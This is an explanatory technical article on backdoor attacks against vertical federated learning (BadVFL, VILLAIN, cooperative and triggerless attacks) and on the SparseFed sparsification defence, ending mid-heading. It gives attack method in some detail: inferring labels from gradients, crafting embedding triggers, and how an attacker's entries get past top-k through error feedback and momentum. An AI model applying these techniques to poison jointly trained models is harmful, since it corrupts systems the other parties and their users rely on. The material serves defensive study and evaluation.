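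The experiments involved two passive parties, one of them malicious, and an active party that held only the labels. One dataset was NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs with text tags, which the model had to sort into buildings, grass, animals, water and people. The honest passive party held 634 image features and the malicious one held 1,000 text features. The attacker used a semantic trigger and wanted the model to classify a photograph as buildings whenever its last text feature equalled 1. Only 152 of the 60,000 training photographs met this condition; 125 of them showed animals and three showed buildings. The other dataset was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The honest party held the top half of each image and the attacker held the bottom half. The attacker whitened four pixels near the bottom right corner in 600 of the 60,000 training images.

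When the active party had no trainable layers or other defence, accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor stayed high over a range of amplification factors, and Liu, Yi and Chen chose 10. They show these results only as curves, with no figure for the success rate, and only 102 photographs in the NUS-WIDE test set have the trigger. When the active party had trainable layers, the attack still worked on NUS-WIDE but failed on MNIST.

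Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, tried gradient replacement on four other datasets. It succeeded 99% of the time on images of breast tissue, 52% on film reviews, 44% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on photographs from ImageNet. The film-review figure may not show that the attack worked, because the reviews have only two classes and their definition of success doesn't exclude samples that already belong to the target class, so a clean model could score about 50%. Main-task accuracy also fell by 3.5 to 6.6 percentage points, which they attribute to the random vectors. They found that the outcome depended heavily on which target-class sample the attacker knew. That may be partly because the gradient returned for a sample soon becomes tiny if the model learns that sample quickly.

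### Finding samples of the target class

In gradient replacement, most of the poisoned samples belong to other classes, so the top model's training works against the backdoor. Later attacks avoid this by putting the trigger only on training samples whose true label is the target class. The active party's own training then teaches the top model to associate the trigger with that class. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because it needs no false labels, but the attacker must still find enough samples of the target class.

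One known sample can be enough to find the rest, even when the active party has trainable layers. Suppose the top model is a single linear layer, and let $W_j$ be the weights that connect the attacker's embedding $H$ to the score for class $j$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker receives is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H} = \sum_j s_j W_j - W_y = \sum_j s_j\,(W_j - W_y)$$

where the second step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. Samples of the same class share the term $W_y$, so their gradients tend to point in similar directions. The gradient is also short when the model is nearly certain of the right class, because $s_y$ is then close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0. (Xuan and colleagues write the gradient simply as $W_y$, which conveys the idea about direction but leaves out the effect of the probabilities.)

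BadVFL, an attack by Xuan and colleagues, infers labels from the direction of the gradients. The attacker starts with one sample known to belong to the target class. In each batch, the attacker picks five other samples at random and sends the known sample's embedding in place of theirs, so the gradients that come back differ only because of the samples' labels and the other party's features. If a gradient has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the known sample's gradient (1 would mean exactly the same direction), the attacker assumes the sample belongs to the target class. The guesses were right for most classes of CIFAR-10, although a few dogs were mistaken for cats. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack became less effective as the top model gained hidden layers, because the attacker picked more samples from the wrong classes.

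Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, use the gradient's length. The attacker sends a sample's real embedding and notes the gradient $g_i$. The next time that sample comes up, it sends the known sample's embedding instead and notes the new gradient $\hat g_i$. It assigns the sample to the target class if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat g_i \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \le \theta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert g_i \rVert \le \mu$$

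for two thresholds $\theta$ and $\mu$. If the sample belongs to another class, the swapped embedding makes the prediction worse and the gradient longer. Swapping embeddings for every sample would disturb training, so the attacker also trains a small classifier to pick likely candidates, 14 out of each batch of 128 on CIFAR-10. There, 96% of the samples that VILLAIN assigned to the target class really belonged to it. Two earlier methods, which train a classifier on a few labelled samples, managed 68% and 76%.

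*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) shares its name with the attack by Xuan and colleagues, but it relies on a classifier to guess the labels of the training samples. The attacker has some labelled samples from outside the training data, 40 in the case of CIFAR-10. It runs them through its own network and trains the classifier on the resulting embeddings. The attack worked almost as well when the labelled samples covered only four of the ten classes, as long as those four included the classes the attacker cared about.

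How well these methods work depends on when the attacker uses them. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients reveal classes only early in training, and that embeddings don't reveal them until the attacker's network has learned something. The formula above suggests that gradients become less useful because they shrink towards zero once the model is confident about most of its training samples. In Naseri and colleagues' 100-round training runs on CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker switched from inferring labels to planting the backdoor at round 60. The success rate was 35% if it switched at round 10, because its labels were poor, and 37% if it switched at round 90, because too little training remained.

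Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, avoid the timing problem by inferring labels before training starts, without any gradients from the server. Several malicious parties, five out of ten in the main tests, already know the labels of fewer than 1% of the samples. They share their features, so each sees more of every sample. Each then trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sample into a short code and reconstructs the sample from it. An extra term in the loss pulls the codes of known target-class samples together and pushes those of other classes away. A classifier trained on the codes picks out likely target-class samples, and the attackers settle the final list by majority vote. They use a single list so that each sample on it gets the whole trigger. In one CIFAR-10 test, the success rate was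 99% with the vote and 34% when each attacker followed its own list.

This attack was harder to disrupt because the attackers don't need the server's gradients to find the labels, though they still use them to train their networks. When Lee and colleagues had the server add a very small amount of noise to its gradients, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 94% to 90%, while VILLAIN's fell from 67% to 2%.

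### Making the model learn the trigger

A sample of the target class already contains features that identify its class, so the top model can identify the class without learning the trigger. To remove those features, Xuan and colleagues have the attacker replace its part of each chosen sample with its part of another random sample. The attacker then adds the trigger, which is a white square for images. The trigger is now the only thing in the attacker's data that consistently accompanies the target label. Without the replacement step, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped from 95% to 46%.

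Poisoning more samples didn't necessarily help. On ImageNet, the attack weakened once the attacker poisoned more than 3% of the training data. Xuan and colleagues explain that the attacker was then sending so many wrong features that the top model relied more on the other party's features.

Lee and colleagues use their autoencoders for a similar purpose. Each attacker generates new images that resemble the target class and puts its share of the trigger on them. The attackers can either split one large trigger between them or each add a small one. The generated images are harder to recognise than real ones, so the server relies more on the trigger, but they still look enough like the target class to keep main-task accuracy up. When the attackers used real images instead, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 98% to 12%.

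VILLAIN puts the trigger in the embedding. For an embedding $e$, the attacker sends

$$\hat e = e + \beta\, m \odot (\delta, \delta, -\delta, -\delta, \dots)$$

where $m$ is a mask that selects the entries that vary most between samples, $\delta$ is the average standard deviation of those entries, $\beta$ sets the trigger's strength (0.4 by default) and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A change to entries that vary a lot anyway is harder to notice. During training, the attacker randomly leaves out parts of the trigger and makes it slightly stronger or weaker, so that the top model doesn't learn only one exact pattern. Before the attack, it also trains its own network with a higher learning rate, which makes the top model depend more on its embeddings.

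With the same method of label inference, VILLAIN's trigger succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 24% for a fixed pattern that overwrote part of the embedding. Bai and colleagues also tried putting small triggers in the input instead of the embedding, and these succeeded more than 98% of the time on five of their six datasets.

Naseri and colleagues keep the trigger in the input and choose its position separately for each image. The attacker calculates which small window of the image most affects its own classifier's loss and puts the trigger there. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 62% when the trigger was placed at random. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one class, for example dogs as cats. It can't change the labels, so it copies some of the dog images, adds the trigger to the copies and submits them in place of some cat images.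 The active party then pairs them with the label "cat". The attack worked best on pairs of classes with similar embeddings, with a success rate of 89% for dogs and cats, but main-task accuracy fell from 81% to 76%.

### What the attacker has to know

The table compares the reported results on CIFAR-10. In each case the attacker poisoned about 1% of the training data. (Naseri and colleagues give a figure of 10%, but they describe it as a share of the target class, which makes up a tenth of the dataset.)

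| Attack | Labelled samples needed | Place of the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient replacement | One, from the target class | Input | 44% (as tested by Xuan and colleagues) |
| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | One, from the target class | Input | 95% |
| VILLAIN (Bai and colleagues) | One, from the target class | Embedding | 99% |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 40, from several classes | Input | 85–89% |
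| Cooperative attack (Lee and colleagues) | 350, from several classes | Input, split among five attackers | 94% |

These rates don't show which attack is best, because the networks and the number of parties differ. The first four come from tests with a single attacker holding half of each image or, in the last case, with five attackers among ten parties. When Lee and colleagues ran the earlier attacks in their own ten-party system, the version of BadVFL by Xuan and colleagues succeeded 36% of the time and VILLAIN 67%. They had to adapt both attacks from one attacker to five, which may have put the attacks at a disadvantage. The results for BadVFL also varied greatly between runs depending on which sample the attackers knew at the start.

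All these attacks depend on the attacker being able to recognise at least some samples of the target class. Zhao and colleagues object to this assumption because the active party can keep the task secret. They conclude that no existing attack is feasible for a passive party that knows nothing about the task, and report that the published success rates mostly don't carry over to realistic data.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is the Trigger Essential?* that a little labelled data is a reasonable assumption, because the parties agree on the purpose of training and typically share a few examples beforehand. This seems plausible for a bank and a retailer that have negotiated a contract, and a retailer that knows the model predicts defaults could probably find one customer who has defaulted. But if the bank keeps the purpose secret, a few extra samples won't help unless the retailer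 can tell which class they belong to. Even the negative entry in a softmax gradient shows only that a customer belongs to, say, class two, not whether class two means "will repay" or "will default".

### Compared with horizontal attacks

An attacker in vertical federated learning doesn't have to overcome averaging, so it doesn't need the large multipliers used in model replacement. It also takes part in every training step instead of waiting for the server to select it.

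Other parties can still dilute the attacker's influence, because the top model uses their embeddings too. VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 99% with two or four parties, but 66% with eight and 24% with sixteen. On handwritten digits, an easier task, it was still 87% with sixteen. Naseri and colleagues report 77% on CIFAR-10 for one attacker among ten parties, but that attacker poisoned twice as many samples as in their two-party tests and chose the pair of classes easiest to confuse. Most vertical systems have only a few parties, so dilution probably protects fewer of them than averaging does in horizontal training.

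The vertical attacker's main disadvantage is that it sees and controls only part of the model. A horizontal attacker can train a backdoored version of the whole model with any loss and test the result before sending its update. A passive party has to accept the active party's loss and cannot test its backdoor during training. It may find out whether the backdoor works only once the model is in use, and only if the active party shares the predictions.

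A party without labels also takes part in the finished model's predictions. A horizontal attacker has to leave its backdoor in the finished model, because each client then runs its own copy. Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that a vertical attacker doesn't need to plant anything. Their attacker follows the protocol throughout training and only records its embeddings, which it sorts into classes using a few labelled samples. When the model is in use, the attacker replaces the embedding of a chosen sample with an amplified and slightly altered version of a typical target-class embedding. On five datasets, this succeeded between 2 and 50 times as often as three earlier backdoor attacks, and it still worked well with 32 passive parties.

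Liu, Lou and colleagues call this a triggerless backdoor, although it doesn't fit the usual definition because training hasn't put any hidden behaviour into the model. Attacks such as VILLAIN also send altered embeddings when the model is in use, so part of their success may come from those embeddings rather than from the poisoned training. A defence that changes only the gradients sent during training could do little about that part.

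## What is gradient sparsification, and why might it stop a backdoor?

Gradient sparsification keeps the few largest entries of a gradient or update and sets the rest to zero. Engineers developed it to save bandwidth when many machines train one model. Researchers later proposed it as a defence against backdoors, hoping that most of an attacker's contribution is in entries too small to be kept.

### Top-k and the drop rate

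The usual rule is top-k. For a vector $v$ with $d$ entries,

$$\mathrm{top}_k(v)_i = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } |v_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest magnitudes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$, the vector (0.3, −2, 0.1, 0.9) becomes (0, −2, 0, 0.9). Some papers instead state the drop rate, $1 - k/d$, which is the share of entries set to zero. Here it is 50%, but systems that train large networks often use 97% to 99.9%.

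Top-k loses less than the drop rate suggests. No discarded entry is larger than any entry that survives, so the discarded ones hold at most their proportional share of the squared length:

$$\lVert \mathrm{top}_k(v) - v \rVert^2 \;\le\; \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert v \rVert^2$$

In the example, sparsification removes half of the entries but only 2% of the squared length. Theoretical work such as *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) relies on an inequality of this form because it guarantees that the compressed vector still resembles the original.

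A server could also keep $k$ entries at random and multiply them by $d/k$, which gives the original vector on average. Top-k doesn't, because it keeps the largest entries every time, so a parameter whose gradient is always small would never change.

### Saving bandwidth, and error feedback

When several machines train one network, they can spend more time exchanging gradients than computing them. Lin, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Gradient Compression*, found that 99.9% of this exchange was redundant. In 2015, Strom had already tried sending only the gradient entries above a fixed threshold, but a good threshold was hard to choose. Aji and Heafield then set the threshold so that a fixed share of entries passed. This cut traffic by 99% on a translation task and lowered the translation score by 0.3%.

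In the method of Lin and colleagues, each machine keeps a store of unsent entries. It adds its new gradient to the store, sends the largest entries of the total and keeps the rest for later. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $e_t$ is the store, then

$$p_t = g_t + e_t, \qquad m_t = \mathrm{top}_k(p_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = p_t - m_t$$

where $m_t$ is the message the machine sends. This is error feedback. If a parameter has a gradient of 0.01 at every step, its stored entry reaches 1 after 100 steps and may then be large enough to send. All the messages so far plus the current store always add up to the sum of all the gradients, so error feedback delays small entries without losing them.

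The delay can be long. At a drop rate of 99.9%, most parameters changed only once every 600 to 1,000 steps. By then, some of the stored gradient described a model that no longer existed, and the simple version of the method lost more than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues made several corrections:

- They raised the drop rate gradually from 75% to 99.9% early in training.
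- They clipped gradients on each machine, to prevent occasional huge gradients from disrupting training. (They weren't trying to stop attackers.)
- They adjusted the method for momentum, a running total of past gradients that many training methods use to smooth their steps. When a machine sent an entry, it also cleared that entry's momentum, so that old gradients didn't keep pushing the parameter.

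With these changes, sparsification compressed gradients by a factor of 270 to 600 without reducing accuracy. For one widely used image network, each gradient shrank from 97 MB to 0.35 MB.

Top-k with error feedback is now used to train language models too. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained a model with 512 million parameters on eight machines that exchanged about 3% of the entries in their updates. The model reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.76 when trained with a similar method that sent every entry. They suspect that the store of unsent entries helps in the same way as momentum.

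In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train a model with 72 billion parameters, in a run that strangers could join over the internet. Each participant sent 64 of every 4,096 entries, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made each message about 146 times smaller than one containing every entry at 32 bits. They also multiplied the store by 0.95 each round, so old entries slowly faded.

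A newer form of error feedback stores something different. As Valdeira, Xavier and colleagues (2024) explain in *Communication-efficient Vertical Federated Learning via Compressed Error Feedback*, the receiver keeps a running copy $s_t$ of the sender's vector $v_t$, and the sender transmits only a compressed correction:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \mathcal{C}(v_{t+1} - s_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the compression rule, for example top-k. The messages are sparse, but the copy needn't be.

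Error feedback is useful for saving bandwidth because it eventually delivers every gradient entry. This is a drawback in a defence because it delivers the attacker's entries too.

### Where to sparsify

To save bandwidth, each client has to sparsify its own update before sending it. Clients hold different data, so they keep different entries, and *SCAPE* (2026) notes that with enough participants the combined vector is no longer sparse. Sparsifying on the client does little to restrain an attacker, who can choose which entries to send without having to compete with other clients' entries. It may even create new openings for attack. *Sparsification Under Siege* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies poisoning attacks on such systems, and *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025) warns that simply adding compression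 to a robust averaging rule can severely weaken the rule.

The server can instead apply top-k after averaging the updates. All clients then share one set of $k$ entries, so a parameter that only one client tries to change is less likely to be selected. This doesn't reduce upload size, because clients must still send their full updates. It works with secure aggregation, since top-k requires only the sum.

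In vertical training, the active party can sparsify the gradients before it returns them to the passive parties. Liu, Yi and Chen tested this using the rule from *Deep Gradient Compression*, and had the active party store the entries it held back. In this setting there are no competing updates to outweigh the attacker's, so if the defence works, it must be because the attacker receives less information or a weaker signal for training its own network.

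### The SparseFed algorithm

In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) proposed sparsification at the server. To their knowledge, they were the first to use it as a defence in federated learning. They had in mind a setting where each phone takes part only once, so the server can't build up a record of which phones are trustworthy. For that reason, SparseFed doesn't try to identify attackers.

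Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the joint model at round $t$, $L$ the clipping limit and $W$ the server's store of unused entries, which starts at zero. In each round:

1. The server picks $n$ clients at random and sends them $\theta_t$.
2. Each client $i$ trains on its own data and computes an update $u_i$.
3. Norm clipping shortens any $u_i$ longer than $L$ to length $L$.
4. The server takes the plain average, $u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$.
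5. It adds the average to the store: $W \leftarrow W + u$.
6. It picks out the $k$ largest entries of the store: $\Delta = \mathrm{top}_k(W)$.
7. It removes them from the store: $W \leftarrow W - \Delta$.
8. It applies them to the model with learning rate $\lambda_t$: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda_t \Delta$.

(The paper writes the last step with a minus sign, as if the updates were gradients.)

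The pseudocode has the client perform step 3, but a malicious client would skip it, so the server has to do the clipping or check it. Secure aggregation would require a cryptographic proof of clipping. Panda and colleagues sketch one and estimate that it would take a recent phone less than thirty seconds, but they leave the details to future work.

Step 4 gives every client equal weight, so an attacker gains nothing by lying about how much data it holds.

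Steps 5 to 7 are error feedback, with a single store at the server. They are included to help ordinary learning. Panda and colleagues prove that, without attackers, SparseFed eventually converges at the same rate as standard training. Their proof depends on error feedback and assumes that each client makes only one pass over its data per round.

The server must also choose $k$. If $k$ is too small, the model hardly learns, so Panda and colleagues suggest raising $k$ until top-k discards only a tolerable share of some sample gradients.

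Clipping makes it harder for an attacker to get its parameters into the top $k$, because that takes large entries and clipping limits the length of the whole update to $L$. If the attacker spreads a change evenly over $m$ parameters, each entry can be at most $L/\sqrt{m}$, and averaging then divides it by $n$. Honest clients can reach the top $k$ with smaller entries because many of them push the same parameters in the same direction. Top-k should therefore drop the parameters that only a few clients push, but this protects the model only if the backdoor needs those parameters. If an attacker can build its backdoor from parameters that honest clients are also changing, it doesn't have to get them into the top $k$ by itself.

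### A worked example

Suppose the model has six parameters, the clipping limit is 1.3 and $k$ is 2. Nine honest clients each send (1, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), and one attacker, whose backdoor depends on the fifth parameter, sends (0, 0, 0, 0, 1.3, 0). The honest updates have length 1.28 and the attacker's has length 1.3, so clipping changes none of them. Their average is

$$(0.9,\; 0.72,\; 0.09,\; 0,\; 0.13,\; 0)$$

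The server applies 0.9 and 0.72 to the first two parameters, and the fifth doesn't change. The attacker's entry was the largest any client sent, but averaging cut it to a tenth of its size, while the honest entries kept nine-tenths of theirs.

Without clipping, the attacker could send an entry of 10. The average for the fifth parameter would then be 1.0, the largest of all. Top-k would help the attacker, because the server would apply that value and drop the honest 0.72. Panda and colleagues saw the same failure in a test without clipping, where the attackers changed the model's predictions on all the images they had chosen.

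If each client applied top-k to its own update, the attacker's only non-zero entry would survive. The average would be (0.9, 0.72, 0, 0, 0.13, 0), so the first round would change the fifth parameter and leave the third unchanged, even though nine honest clients' updates included a small change to the third.

Under SparseFed, the attacker's 0.13 stays in the server's store after the first round. If every client sends the same update each time, the store grows like this:

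| Round | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 5 (attacker) | Parameters the server changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1 and 5 |

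In round six, the attacker's entry overtakes the second parameter's and the server applies it. The fifth parameter moves by 0.78, exactly as far as it would have moved over six rounds of plain averaging. The server applies the attacker's change even before the honest clients' change to the third parameter, because the attacker's large update outweighs the nine honest clients' small updates combined.

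Other versions of error feedback change the timing. If the store faded by 5% per round, as in *Covenant-72B*, the attacker's entry would get through in round seven. The newer form, with a running copy, would let it through in round two. Momentum also helps the attacker. In the version of SparseFed with momentum, the server keeps a vector $R_t = 0.9R_{t-1} + u_t$, adds that to the store instead of $u_t$, and clears the momentum of each entry it applies. The honest clients' two largest entries lose their momentum every round, but the attacker's entry keeps accumulating momentum and gets through in round three, with 0.729 against 0.72.

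Real training is harder for the attacker than this example. Clients don't repeat the same update every round. If honest clients' data contradict the backdoor, their updates push the fifth parameter the other way and cancel some or all of the stored entry. But if no updates oppose it, a single contribution of 0.13 can stay in SparseFed's store indefinitely. It may still be applied to the model late in training, when honest updates are smaller and a smaller entry can reach the top $k$.

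### How far can an attacker move the model?

Panda and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for sparsification, based on how errors build up over many rounds. If an attacker changes the model slightly in one round, honest clients start the next round from the altered model and compute slightly different updates, which moves the model further from where it would have been. Panda and colleagues criticise earlier defences for limiting the damage in a single round while ignoring this build-up.

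They compare two training runs, one clean and one poisoned, and calculate a certified radius, a distance that the two final models can't exceed whatever the attacker does within its limits. They measure distance by the L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The symbols are:

- $d$, the number of parameters in the model
- $k$, the number of parameters the server changes per round
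- $\rho$, the attacker's power: in each round it can add any vector with an L1 norm of at most $\rho$ to the average update
- $c$, the sensitivity of honest updates: if two models are a distance $D$ apart, no entry of the honest average changes by more than $cD$
- $\Lambda$, the sum of the learning rates $\lambda_t$ over all rounds
- $\gamma$, the largest possible L1 distance between a round's average update and the sparse vector that the server applies

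Without sparsification, the certified radius is

$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + dc)^{\Lambda}\,\rho$$

and with it,

$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + wc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma), \qquad w = \min(d,\, 2k)$$

To see where these come from, let $D_t$ be the distance between the two models after round $t$. Without sparsification, each of the $d$ entries of the honest average can differ between the runs by $cD_{t-1}$, and the attacker adds at most $\rho$, so

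$$D_t \;\le\; (1 + \lambda_t\, dc)\,D_{t-1} + \lambda_t\,\rho$$

With sparsification, each run changes only $k$ parameters, so at most $2k$ parameters change in one run or the other. Only those can add to the distance. The average updates differ on them by at most $wcD_{t-1} + \rho$ in total. What the server applies can differ from the average by up to $\gamma$ in each run, which adds $2\gamma$:

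$$D_t \;\le\; (1 + \lambda_t\, wc)\,D_{t-1} + \lambda_t\,(\rho + 2\gamma)$$

Each round multiplies the existing distance by a growth factor and adds a new amount, so the distance compounds over the rounds. Sparsification lowers the growth factor but increases the amount added each round by $2\gamma$.

Sparsification therefore doesn't always improve the bound. For the six-parameter model with $k = 2$, $c = 1/4$ and two rounds at a learning rate of 1, the radius is $12.5\rho$ without sparsification and $8(\rho + 2\gamma)$ with it, so sparsification gives the smaller bound only if $\gamma$ is below about $0.28\rho$. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that sparsification makes the bound for a single round worse, but argue that its benefit over the whole of training outweighs this.

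The proof relies on how many parameters can change, not which ones, so it would work equally well for any other rule that changed $k$ of them and kept $\gamma$ small. Because it doesn't use the intuition behind SparseFed, that attackers push unusual parameters, the theorem is a separate argument for the method and doesn't confirm that intuition.

### How loose the bound is

The theorem needs $\rho$ to be a limit on the attacker's L1 norm, but Panda and colleagues set $\rho = pL$, where $p$ is the share of malicious clients. This limits the L2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is what clipping controls. A vector of four entries of 0.5 has an L2 norm of 1 but an L1 norm of 2. In general, the L1 norm of a vector with $d$ entries can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times its L2 norm. The network they used for CIFAR-10 has 6,568,640 parameters, so the correct value of $\rho$ could be about 2,563 times the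 one they give.

The extra term $\gamma$ can be larger still. Panda and colleagues show that for SparseFed it is at most

$$\gamma = 2L\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$$

where $\omega$ is the largest share of the store's L1 norm that top-k leaves behind in any round. If that share is a half and 2% of clients are malicious, $2\gamma$ is 200 times as large as even the corrected $\rho$.

Both problems are small next to the exponential factor. Panda and colleagues calculate $c$ only for a single-layer network with inputs between 0 and 1, not for the much deeper network in their experiments. By the softmax formula in the previous section, each entry of the single-layer network's gradient is an input multiplied by a predicted probability $s$, or by $s - 1$ for the true class. Changing one weight by a small amount changes the entry by at most $s(1-s)$ times that amount, and $s(1-s)$ never exceeds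 $1/4$.

Using $c = 1/4$ anyway, with $k = 50{,}000$, gives

$$1 + dc = 1{,}642{,}161, \qquad 1 + wc = 25{,}001$$

Sparsification makes the base of the exponential about 66 times smaller. Training on CIFAR-10 took 2,400 rounds, with a learning rate that rose to a peak of 0.2 and fell again. If the learning rate started and ended near zero, $\Lambda$ was about 240. The exponential factor is then about $10^{1492}$ without sparsification and $10^{1056}$ with it. Both are too large to rule out any change an attacker might want to make.

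For learning rates this low, the published formula also gives a smaller radius than the proof supports. The last step of the proof needs $1 + \lambda_t wc \le (1 + wc)^{\lambda_t}$, which is true only if the learning rate is at least 1. The round-by-round inequality doesn't have this problem, and compounding it directly over the same 2,400 rounds gives a factor of about $10^{12{,}200}$ without sparsification and $10^{7{,}800}$ with it.

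Panda and colleagues accept that their bound may not be tight, but they expect a defence with a smaller bound to be more robust in practice. The distances they measured on CIFAR-10 were at least in the predicted order. The poisoned and clean models were about 31,000 apart in L1 norm with SparseFed and 73,000 apart with clipping alone.

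## How well did server-side sparsification work in its own tests?

The bound in the previous section is too loose to guarantee anything, so the case for SparseFed rests on the experiments that Panda and colleagues published with it at the AISTATS machine-learning conference in 2022. On CIFAR-10, attackers succeeded every time against clipping alone, but only 4.6% of the time against SparseFed. But the paper also contains less favourable figures, and few of its tests involve a backdoor in the usual sense.

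### The simulated clients and attackers

Most earlier studies had simulated 100 clients or fewer. For CIFAR-10, Panda and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images among 10,000 clients, each of which held five images of a single class. A hundred clients took part in each of 2,400 rounds. Most tests had 100 or 200 malicious clients (1–2% of the total), so a typical round included one or two attackers.

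The attackers took images from outside the training data, usually 500, gave each a random wrong label and tried to make the joint model predict those labels. The attack success rate is the share of these images to which the model gave the attackers' label. A clean model with 90% accuracy would score about 1% by chance, because it would mislabel a tenth of the images and about one in nine of those errors would match the attackers' label.

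The attackers used projected gradient descent to make full use of the clipping limit, which was 5 in the main comparison. They also colluded, in that all the attackers in a round sent the same update. Even without collusion, ten malicious clients out of 10,000 could make an undefended model mislabel about 97% of the 500 images, while ordinary accuracy fell from 90% to 83%.

For handwriting, Panda and colleagues used FEMNIST, a collection of characters from about 3,500 writers. They split each writer's characters among nine or ten clients, making 35,000 in total, so each client needed to take part only once. A thousand of the clients were malicious and tried to make the model classify every seven as a one. Sun and colleagues had given their attackers a narrower goal, in one case getting the model to misclassify about 300 sevens by 30 chosen writers.

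The attackers achieved the wider goal only when they split the sevens into smaller batches for training. With batches of 300 to 1,200, they changed how the model classified nearly every seven. With all 3,000 in one batch, they changed about a hundredth as many. Panda and colleagues explain that an attacker whose batch is too large makes too little progress in the rounds it joins, and honest clients then undo that progress.

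### The main comparison

The SparseFed paper compares its defence with clipping alone and with several rules that replace the average. Trimmed mean sorts the values that clients sent for each parameter, drops the few highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to collect updates that lie close to others, then takes their trimmed mean. Every defence in the table also clipped the updates.

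| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | Training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | Training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better. Krum and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter, don't appear because the model failed to learn with either.

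SparseFed's result on CIFAR-100 is much weaker than its others. This dataset has 100 classes, so a clean model would almost never produce the attackers' random labels by chance. The attack's 23% success rate therefore means that a good part of it still worked.

Collusion largely explains Bulyan's poor results. Colluding attackers send identical updates, which are at distance zero from each other, so Krum scores them as typical. When 100 attackers on CIFAR-10 didn't collude, Bulyan with clipping held them to 10%. Trimmed mean has a different weakness. It removes only extreme values, so it keeps the many attacker entries that are close to zero.

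The simulated data also put these rules at a disadvantage. The rules rely on similarity between honest clients' updates, and clients that each hold five images of one class send updates with little in common. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that real clients may not hold data from only one class. A server without secure aggregation might also detect that two updates were identical.

SparseFed's poisoned model also ended up closest to the clean one, which the paper presents as confirmation of its theory. But distance is only a rough guide to whether an attack has worked. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked less often against Bulyan than against trimmed mean, even though Bulyan's model ended up slightly further from the clean one (68,000 against 64,000 in L1 norm).

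Panda and colleagues also tested attackers who only wanted to ruin the model. On Fashion-MNIST, they raised the error rate to 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes, under both Bulyan and trimmed mean. With SparseFed, the error rate was 20%.

### Sparsification without clipping

The test without clipping, mentioned in the previous section, had 100 attackers among 10,000 clients. Top-k stopped the same attack completely when the clipping limit was 3, so the evidence supports using top-k with clipping but not alone.

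The limit also has to stay close to the size of honest updates, which may explain why the appendix gives an attack success rate of 25.6%, rather than 4.6%, against SparseFed on CIFAR-10 with 200 attackers among 10,000 clients. For 500 images, that means 128 are mislabelled instead of 23. In the same appendix table, the success rate is 92.6% against Bulyan and 100% against trimmed mean.

Another appendix table suggests that the difference arises because clients in ordinary federated averaging multiply their gradients by the learning rate before sending them. The learning rate in these tests fell almost to zero by the end of training, and honest updates shrank with it. If the server's limit stays at 5, an attacker can send an update hundreds of times longer than an honest one and take most of the top $k$ places.

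The server can avoid this by having clients send plain gradients, clipping those, and then applying the learning rate. When Panda and colleagues did this, the attack's success rate against SparseFed fell by 20 points to 5.6%, which implies 25.6% for the ordinary version. They also propose lowering the clipping limit along with the learning rate. The 4.6% in the main comparison probably comes from a version with one of these corrections, but the paper isn't clear about this.

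SparseFed beat the other defences either way, but the discrepancy affects how much protection a user should expect. Someone who added top-k and a fixed clipping limit to ordinary federated averaging would be closer to the 25.6% case, where attackers still achieve about a quarter of their goal.

Sending plain gradients also uses more bandwidth, because each gradient covers only one training step, while clients normally take several steps between messages. Panda and colleagues call training this way unrealistic unless clients compress what they send, so they tested SparseFed with FetchSGD, in which each client sends a compressed summary of its gradient and the server estimates the largest entries of the total. This combination cut communication tenfold and still stopped the attack.

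### The cost in accuracy

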